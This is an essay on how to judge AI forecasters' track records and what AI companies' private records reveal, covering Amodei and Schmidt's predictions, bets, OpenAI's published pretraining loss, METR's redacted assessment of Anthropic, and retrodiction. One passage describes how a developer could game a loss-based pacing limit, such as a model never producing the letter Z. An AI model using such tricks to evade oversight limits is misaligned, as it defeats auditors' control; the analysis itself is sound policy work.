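The spokesperson's figure and the *Science* result come from another article in Fortune (2026), published two days after the one that misstated the deadline.

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, made the most careful attempt to judge the forecast. Redwood gave Amodei the benefit of the doubt by assuming that he meant only Anthropic's code. It counted lines that engineers merged into a shared code base and left out scripts that are run once and thrown away. By this measure, the forecast had failed. If every useful throwaway script counted, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, but few people would have thought Amodei was including those scripts.

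Amodei told an interviewer that his prediction about AI writing 90% of code was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of its customers. When the interviewer asked whether AI was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said it was on many teams, but "not uniformly". Journalists reported the first answer. In early 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the prediction had come true "at least at some places". He called the share of lines written by AI "a very weak criterion" because people had wrongly taken him to mean that 90% of software engineers would be unnecessary.

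He has a point about the engineers, since he had listed the work that would remain for them. He is less convincing about where the prediction applied. In March 2025 he was answering a question about the job market in general when he spoke of a world in which AI writes "the code", and nobody in the audience could have guessed that he meant one company. If the prediction covered all code, he was badly wrong, since AI was still writing well under half of it in January 2026. On the reading that favours him most, what he predicted was at least a few months late. He was right that the share would rise quickly.

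### Schmidt on AI mathematicians

Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with foreseeing the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made that forecast at least three times in 2025, and it changed each time.

| Said in 2025 | What AI would equal | Deadline | Mathematics around that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The best graduate students | April 2026 | Mathematicians were using AI to prove new results |
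| July | World-class mathematicians | July 2026 | Perfect scores at the olympiad, and more than a dozen open questions settled by mid-August |
| December | "AI mathematicians" | December 2026 | The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis were solved |

The April version comes from a talk on April 10, according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*. Schmidt said that "we believe, as an industry" that within a year there would be AI mathematicians at the "tippy top of graduate math programs". His prediction was about right. The Algorithmic Bridge judged that, by the end of 2025, AI was better at mathematics than students but worse than professors. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), published three days after the deadline, reported that mathematicians could do in a day what had once taken them weeks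 or months. AI still had clear limits that spring. In February, eleven leading mathematicians had given AI systems and their users a week to solve ten research problems, and Scientific American called the results mixed.

In July Schmidt raised the standard to "world-class" and called the forecast "likely in my opinion", as quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*. Whether he met this deadline depends on whose assessment is used. In late August 2026 Schneier and Rafi (2026), in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, granted that AI was producing stunning PhD-level results but thought it "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The next month OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Howlett (2026), in *The summer AI ate math*, described mathematicians facing machines that surpass the most brilliant human minds. By that account, Schmidt was at most about two months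 late.

The Harvard Crimson (2025) reported that by December 2025 he was saying "many people believe" there would be AI mathematicians in the next year. He now gave no standard, attributed the belief to others, and moved the deadline to the end of 2026. Someone who always expects a thing within a year will eventually be right, so the July version deserves the most weight, since it set the highest standard and he stated it as his own view.

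The scope is still open to argument, because mathematicians do more than prove theorems. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), written a week after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, notes that people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. In *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, Marcus had dismissed predictions that AI would soon do Nobel-calibre science as "absurd". He argued that human scientists still chose the research goals and that this would not "magically change next year". VentureBeat's account suggests that he was right about the goals. But he also cited AI's weak grasp of logic and originality, and after the proofs of 2026 that seems to describe only the models of early 2025.

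When OpenAI released its 722 papers, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the company had not disclosed the method. He wrote that the new system might be a step towards AGI or might have "no generality whatsoever" outside subjects where a computer can check the answer. His doubt is reasonable, but Schmidt's forecast about mathematicians did not depend on whether the system generalizes.

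Schmidt also predicted in the April talk that AI would replace "the vast majority of programmers" within a year, which had plainly not happened by April 2026. A fair account of his record includes this prediction as well as what he said about mathematics.

### Bets

Opponents who bet have to agree on terms before they know the result, and neither would accept terms that only the other could win. In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet $100 with Vitor, a commenter on his blog, on whether AI image generators would learn compositionality, the ability to give each object the right properties and the right relations to other objects. Gary Marcus had just called compositionality "the wall". *Gary Marcus*, an entry in a wiki about Alexander's blog, includes a post from that April in which Marcus complained that the best system could not even draw a red cube and a blue cube reliably.

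Alexander and Vitor chose five descriptions, such as a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Alexander would win the bet if, by June 2025, an image generator could draw at least three of them correctly in every detail, given ten tries at each. They named Gwern to judge any disagreement.

Three months later Alexander announced that he had won, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Google did not allow Imagen to draw people, so he had replaced the people in the descriptions with robots. Vitor and many readers objected to this and to some of the details, and Alexander withdrew the claim. He claimed victory again in 2025, on much better grounds, after OpenAI's GPT-4o drew the scenes as described. The two sides had written terms, a deadline and a judge, but they had not foreseen that a company might stop its model from drawing people.

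The terms also set a lower bar than they seem to. If a generator gets each scene right only one time in ten, its chance of at least one correct picture in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Alexander would then have about a 77% chance of succeeding on at least three of the five descriptions and winning the bet. The bet tested whether AI could ever draw such scenes, but Marcus's complaint was that it could not do so reliably.

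Bets are further evidence of what people believed, because the odds someone offers imply a minimum level of confidence. Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had helped run GPT-2's staged release at OpenAI, bet on AI progress at 10 to 1, with criteria taken from two of Marcus's earlier essays. A person who risks $10 to win $1 breaks even by winning ten times out of eleven, so whoever offered those odds should have been at least 91% confident. The mathematician Daniel Litt gave an opponent 3 to 1 odds on AI's progress in mathematics, which implies at least 75% confidence. In Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (February 2026), he wrote that he now expected to lose. His odds show his misjudgement more clearly than his published comments, which he said had been cautious and had shown it more in their mood than in their content.

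A bet that nobody accepts is weaker evidence. Marcus (2022) offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 on whether AGI would arrive by 2029. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis drew up five tests, one of which was to watch a film and explain the characters' conflicts and motives. AI would have to pass at least three. Musk did not take the bet, perhaps because he doubted his own forecast, disliked the tests, or did not think the money worth the bother. Marcus still specified in advance what he would accept as AGI, which few sceptics have done.

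### How much of a good record is luck

Suppose 100 commentators each make five predictions by tossing a coin. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so there is a 96% chance that at least one will have a perfect record. On average about three will, and they are the ones people will interview.

It takes a long record to tell experts from lucky guessers. Suppose one commentator in a hundred is an expert who is right 90% of the time, and the rest are guessing and are right half the time. An expert has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting five predictions out of five right. Among 100 commentators we should therefore expect 0.59 experts and 3.09 guessers with perfect records, so someone with a perfect record has only a 16% chance of being an expert. After ten correct predictions out of ten, the chance is 78%.

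Probabilities allow a better comparison between two people, because they show how surprised each was by the outcome. If one person gave an event a 60% chance and another gave it 10%, and the event happened, the evidence favours the first by six to one. If it didn't happen, the evidence favours the second by 90 to 40, or 2.25 to 1. On the olympiad, the evidence favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by about two to one. Ratios from several questions can be multiplied only if the questions are independent, which the four AI tests in the 2022 tournament were not.

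Redwood Research's writer used this method on Amodei's code forecast. He took Amodei's words to imply about a 65% chance that the forecast would come true within six months, and so a 35% chance that it would not, which is what happened. He guessed that his own forecast would have earned him "a little over 1 bit" of credit over Amodei, where one bit means giving the actual outcome twice the probability. That would fit with him giving failure a chance of around 80%, since 80 ÷ 35 is about 2.3. But he had not written down a full forecast beforehand, and hindsight bias distorts people's estimates of what they would have predicted.

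People who correctly predict an extreme event get the most attention, and this may be a mistake. In a 2010 paper subtitled "Success as a Signal of Poor Judgment", Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang used experiments and economists' forecasts published by the *Wall Street Journal*, and found that the forecasters who were best at predicting extreme outcomes tended to have worse records overall. They attribute this to those forecasters making extreme predictions more often. An economist who predicts a crash every year for twenty years will be right about the one crash that happens and wrong in the other nineteen years, while a colleague who never predicts a crash will be wrong only once.

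Mathematical progress in 2026 was an extreme outcome, so this finding is a reason to be cautious about those who foresaw it. Schmidt's forecast about programmers fits the pattern. But it would be wrong to apply the finding mechanically, because it concerns forecasters whose bold calls usually fail, and Todd found that most forecasters expected too little of AI's abilities. In such a period, someone who always expects a lot from AI will do well on average. A reader can only tell whether that success came from insight or temperament by looking at questions where AI disappointed, or at fields where the forecaster had no reason for enthusiasm.

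### Track records built from chosen examples

In June 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel published an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that advanced AI will very probably kill everyone. Garfinkel thought that many people were deferring too much to Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk. He described some of Yudkowsky's earlier views that had turned out wrong or doubtful. For example, Yudkowsky thought when he was young that nanotechnology would probably cause a catastrophe by 2010, and he once believed that his own small group might soon build a powerful AI.

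Many who replied objected to the selection. Garfinkel had looked mainly for mistakes, and some of the oldest dated from when Yudkowsky was about twenty and held views he later publicly abandoned. Critics also complained that the essay gave Yudkowsky too little credit for taking the dangers of AI seriously long before most researchers did. Garfinkel accepted that his account was not balanced, but thought his readers already knew about Yudkowsky's successes and had heard much less about his failures.

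Both sides had a reasonable case. A list of errors is enough to refute the claim that someone is nearly always right, and an error made at twenty is relevant if the person still reasons the same way. But nobody can estimate an accuracy rate from a list of errors, or from a list of successes drawn up in reply. Garfinkel's readers were deferring to Yudkowsky about the size of a danger, and a person can worry about a danger early and still misjudge its size.

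The selection on the two websites differs so much that a reader who visited only one would think Yudkowsky either a poor forecaster or the best in the field. The Archive lists two of his remarks about the arrival of superhuman AI, from 1996 and 2001, both as failures. The Ledger lists his forecast about the olympiad, which is the only success it records.

Luu avoided much of this problem in an earlier review of futurists. He took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so that he was not choosing people whose results he already knew, and graded predictions old enough to check. He found that the predictions were generally wrong, and so was the reasoning behind them. The list still favours people who became famous, some of them for a lucky prediction. A similar review of AI commentators could take everyone who answered a particular survey or spoke at a particular conference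 and grade every dated claim they made that year.

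## Records that AI companies keep private

Outsiders could not determine whether AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code, because only Anthropic could count the lines. Much of the best evidence on the pace of AI progress is also private. A company knows how well each model did in training, when its staff began using it and what its researchers expected next. Outsiders see only the product, some test scores and whatever else the company publishes.

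In November 2026, two of the leading companies disclosed some of this evidence. OpenAI published a record going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic let an outside evaluator study its data, then withheld most of what the evaluator had found most informative. A lawsuit had already revealed private emails and notes from OpenAI's early years.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), developers then reward the model for succeeding at tasks, which teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after pretraining, so lower is better.

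Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate", then does the same for every other token in the test text. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

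Suppose a model gave three tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the loss, is 0.77. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15, so the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity" because it is the logarithm of perplexity.

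OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) conceded that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the industry's need for shared safety standards mattered more. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

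The first column of figures below comes from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other two follow from it. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
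| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

Nobody could have predicted what AI would be able to do in mathematics in 2026 from the difference between 40% and 47%. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point on the day of the post, writing that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The last row is a forecast of that kind. OpenAI deserves some credit for writing it down, but it did not define "transformative", so the forecast will be hard to score.

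### The sudden fall in 2026

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), writing for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and about one at the new rate.

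The old rate is an average over a very uneven period. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, which is more than three and a half years of progress at 0.022 a year. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-5.2, almost three years later, differed little from GPT-4, although the larger GPT-4.5 did better. So the figure of seven compares a fast year with a period in which loss dropped once, early on, and then barely changed.

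That standstill is the main thing outsiders could not have measured before. Throughout 2025 people argued about whether pretraining had stopped producing better models. Raschka, who had kept saying it hadn't, welcomed OpenAI's figures as confirmation. They confirm his view for 2026, and GPT-4.5 is evidence that a bigger model still helped in early 2025. But anyone who said in 2025 that OpenAI's main models were no longer improving much through pretraining was roughly right too. By Zvi's reading, almost all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from the shift to reasoning models.

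It is less clear how surprising the acceleration should have been. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), commenting on METR's analysis, argued that public information already explained most of it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and industry watchers widely believed that the company had failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before. If so, OpenAI was catching up on delayed progress, and loss should not keep falling at the new rate. gw did not claim to be certain, but METR should have discussed the idea. Even so, an outsider who had followed all these reports could have guessed that pretraining had improved, but not by how much.

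The measurements also have problems. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the software splits up the text. If a new method turns the same code into 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model will have a loss about 11% higher, because the same total loss is averaged over fewer tokens. OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi could not tell whether the chart corrects for this. If it doesn't, the change may account for part of the standstill, though it would not explain a fall among later models that all split text the same way. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the whole curve's shape was an artefact. Zvi doubted that, but noted that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

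Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. A historian with only the loss curve couldn't tell why o3 astonished people in December 2024.

In 2026 the mismatch reversed, with loss beginning to fall much faster while two capability indexes stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December METR researchers suggested the mismatch might arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. METR presented this as a hypothesis in a research note that had less review than its usual reports.

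OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to publish its own loss curve twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where Kaplan (2026) remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data.

Future loss figures may be less trustworthy if companies adopt the limits that Pachocki proposed, because companies would then have a reason to make their models' loss look higher. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite and it would pass any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might need to read the training methods and data to catch subtler ones. OpenAI had no such reason to distort the loss of its older models when it trained them, although it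 chose the test data and which models to include.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but that METR still got more access than it expected. METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

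One of the most useful things METR learned was when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Outsiders usually date a model from its release. If staff have been using it for months by then, or the company never releases it, a public timeline of AI progress is wrong about when that level of ability first existed.

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts largely because METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and not everyone on METR's team agreed with it. The main public evidence for it is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, allows for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the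 choice of models. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the speed. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration in October 2026, but thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

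nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun that year, has since offered a simpler explanation. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI coding assistants for that because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later. Perhaps Anthropic was just getting the same benefit from large-scale RL, later than its rival did. This fits the public scores well, and it partly agrees with METR about late 2025. It fits less well with METR's judgement about October 2026, but METR based that judgement partly on evidence that it could not publish.

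Staff impressions were a poor substitute for the missing evidence. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. One researcher's account was more informative. The researcher said people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now they try many more ideas. But a quickly prepared experiment may still have to wait for a training run, and it may fail.

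### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld items included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

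Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the details were commercially sensitive. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it.

METR studied four companies, including Anthropic, earlier in the year and gave no such general warning about that study. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, none of the companies withheld anything important to the conclusions beyond what the report marks as withheld. The subject probably explains the difference. A company can describe how it guards against misbehaving AI agents without helping its competitors much, but a full account of why its research has sped up could show them how to speed up theirs.

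Anthropic also cancelled one planned check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check covered how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one of its own team members had a conflict of interest, having discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

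### The August risk report and the threshold

METR had access to both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

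Anthropic's public sentence was defensible as a best estimate, but it left out the company's doubt. Journalists had similarly dropped the qualification from OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, but here the company dropped its own. The doubt mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

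In May, METR (2026) had already found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate to support the report's conclusion about the same kind of risk. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway, mainly because of evidence that had appeared since. The February report also relied substantially on non-public tests and monitoring, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

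On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows this because the threshold applies if the speed-up is observed or expected. Anthropic could therefore accept that the threshold now applied without accepting METR's view that it might have applied in July.

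This makes the decision hard to judge later. To decide whether Anthropic should have declared the threshold met in August, people would need to know what its researchers expected then, but the company redacted its forecasts, among other things.

### The documents in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Lawsuits can reveal records that companies would not volunteer. In 2024 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who gave it much of its early money, sued the company and its leaders, arguing that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had broken a promise to run it as a non-profit for the public's benefit. Both sides then published old emails, and in January 2026 the court released extracts from Brockman's private notes.

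Some of the emails contain forecasts. In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that as the company got closer to building AI it would "make sense to start being less open". He explained that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI, not that OpenAI had to share its science. Musk replied, "Yup". OpenAI's founders had therefore discussed becoming less open, in private, three years before researchers joked about "ClosedAI" in 2019, thinking that the company was abandoning its principles.

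In December 2018 Musk emailed OpenAI's leaders that, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, the company's chance of being relevant compared with Google was 0%, "not 1%". OpenAI arguably made that change in 2019, when it set up a profit-making arm and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. His email therefore works better as a warning that OpenAI acted on than as an unconditional forecast, which would get the worst possible Brier score.

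Each side picked the passages that helped it. OpenAI used the emails to argue that Musk had known it would need billions of dollars and had himself wanted a for-profit company under his control. Musk's lawyers relied on Brockman's notes from late 2017, in which he wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they turned it into a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI answered that the lawyers had quoted him selectively, and published longer extracts.

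The notes are strong evidence that Brockman was uneasy about what he could honestly promise. They are weaker evidence of a settled plan, since people use private notes to try out ideas they later reject, and OpenAI did not create its for-profit arm until more than a year later. The trial did not resolve this, because in May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding, so the court never ruled on whether anyone had broken a promise.

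Court papers are a selective record because lawyers ask for documents that bear on their legal claims. The claims in this case concerned money, control and promises, so it produced far more about who would run OpenAI than about what its researchers thought their models could do. Judges also let companies keep trade secrets sealed, and the record lacks conversations that nobody wrote down and anything people deleted before they had a duty to keep it. These documents came out because OpenAI's founders fell out, and companies whose founders stayed friends may have equally revealing emails that will never become public. Executives who followed the case have presumably learned to write less down.

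### What the law makes developers write down

California and the European Union now require the largest developers to create some records whether they want to or not.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

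SB 53's rule on redaction is its most useful one for historians. A developer may remove trade secrets and some other sensitive material from the documents it publishes under the law, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, the kind of material it removed and why, and it must keep the unredacted text for five years.

The EU's AI Act relies more on technical files. Since August 2025, developers who put a new general-purpose model on the European market have had to document how they trained and tested it, including their main design choices and the computing power they used. They must give this file to the EU's AI Office on request, but the public gets only a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also assess the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train poses such a risk.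 A company based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the technical file for ten years after the model goes on the market.

New York and Illinois also have such laws. METR's *Notes* lists a January 2026 guide for lab staff that covers them too.

These laws should give later judges much better records than they have for the models of 2020. But most of the new material will go only to officials. California exempts the summaries and incident reports from its public-records law. Neither law requires a company to publish its loss curve, or to keep its researchers' emails and private forecasts. The European duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the market, so there may be no file in Brussels on a model that a company uses only for its own research. California's five-year minimum for keeping unredacted text is also short for a historian. Britain's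 National Archives open many government papers only after twenty years, which is fifteen years after a developer following California's minimum could have destroyed the text.

### Predicting what closed records will show

In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) propose that historians make "retrodictions" while they wait for an archive to open. The historians would write down what they expect the closed records to show, with their reasons and a level of confidence, and check these predictions when the records open. Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments were the model for the proposal, is a co-author.

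They observe that historians already predict what records will show, without admitting it. One historian concluded that Britain and the United States had effectively ended their dispute over Britain's First World War debts in 1940, as Churchill and Roosevelt became close. He had no direct evidence, so this was an implicit prediction about what the papers would show. Documents later found in archives on both sides of the Atlantic showed that the debts caused friction for decades. Because most such predictions are implicit, historians rarely go back to ask why one failed.

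The article describes four ways of making and testing retrodictions:

1. A scholar adds specific predictions to the end of an article or in an appendix. Randall Schweller and William Wohlforth did something like this for the Soviet retreat at the end of the Cold War, before more of the archives had opened.
2. A scholar publishes predictions halfway through a project, then goes to the archive or conducts the interviews.
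3. Someone searches published histories for claims that went beyond the evidence of their time and compares them with what has since come out.
4. Organisers who have seen newly released documents run a tournament, in which historians get the context and predict the contents.

Going back through published histories is the easiest method to start, but old claims are often vague and seldom state a level of confidence. A tournament takes more organising, but it can collect enough answers to show whether some people or methods do better than others.

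Gill and colleagues argue that nobody knows how predictable the past is until someone tests it, though critics might say that history is too particular to predict. They also argue that scholars seldom revise their views openly, though critics might say that historians already revise them when new evidence appears. They do not promise good results. Social scientists who forecast how depression, prejudice and political polarisation would change during the pandemic did no better than ordinary Americans. Retrodiction is still mostly a proposal, so it has no track record comparable to forecasting's.

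AI companies' private records are well suited to this kind of forecasting because some become public within months rather than decades. In mid-November 2026, an outsider could have written that the pretraining of OpenAI's main models had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and given that claim a 70% chance of being true. A week later, the forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.09.

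In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa came close to making a retrodiction. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must be making individual researchers more than twice as productive. The private report that METR read later estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of just under two. Kwa could still be right, because a researcher can become twice as productive without the company's research going twice as fast. A retrodiction has to name the exact quantity, or its author can claim success whatever the documents show.

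The dispute over Anthropic's acceleration would suit what Gill and colleagues call adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree beforehand on what evidence would count. If nostalgebraist is right, the company's records from late 2025 should show a large increase in RL when its progress sped up, and little further gain from AI assistance in 2026. If METR is right about October 2026, the records should show that AI helped researchers get more done each month, even after allowing for changes in training methods. Both sides could put probabilities on these findings now.

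Retrodiction is less reliable with companies than with a national archive, because a company can choose what to release after reading it, whereas the British government usually sets a release date in advance. Suppose a historian gives each of ten closed reports a 70% chance of showing that a company understated its progress, and seven of them do. Her average Brier score over all ten would be 0.21, which is what a well-calibrated forecaster should expect at 70%. If the company releases only the other three, she scores 0.49 and looks like a poor forecaster.

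A forecasting tournament could partly solve this problem, because only the organisers need to see the documents. An evaluator with METR's access could set the questions before reading the files and later publish each participant's average score. The average would have to cover many questions, since a score on a single yes-or-no question would reveal the answer.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

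Anthropic has a serious reason for its redactions. If AI research is speeding up dangerously, a detailed explanation of how one company did it could make the danger worse, and no later correction would undo that. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so the company would have had a motive to make them even without any danger. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason influenced the decision. METR could at least report that the missing evidence mattered, which readers of an ordinary company announcement never learn. It also said that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions, so the arrangement depends on the goodwill of the companies it assesses.

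Keeping these records private hurts people who have to make decisions soon, as well as historians. Tom Davidson, who wrote the successor to Cotra's "biological anchors" model, studies whether AI could improve its own software fast enough to cause runaway progress. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) says the answer depends partly on how companies measure algorithmic progress. Some new methods help a lot in large training runs but hardly at all in small ones, so two ways of measuring the same progress can give very different rates. Davidson had to guess which measure companies use and illustrate his argument with made-up numbers, and he asked the companies to publish the data. Estimates of algorithmic progress are among the items that Anthropic told METR to leave out.

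Much of this information should lose its commercial value quickly. A training method that gives a company an edge in 2026 will be of little use to a competitor in 2031 if progress continues at roughly its present pace. Companies could therefore give the unredacted evidence to an independent archive now, with a fixed opening date, and withhold only what would still be dangerous by then. OpenAI has already taken a bigger commercial risk by publishing the loss of models it was still selling and of one it had not released.
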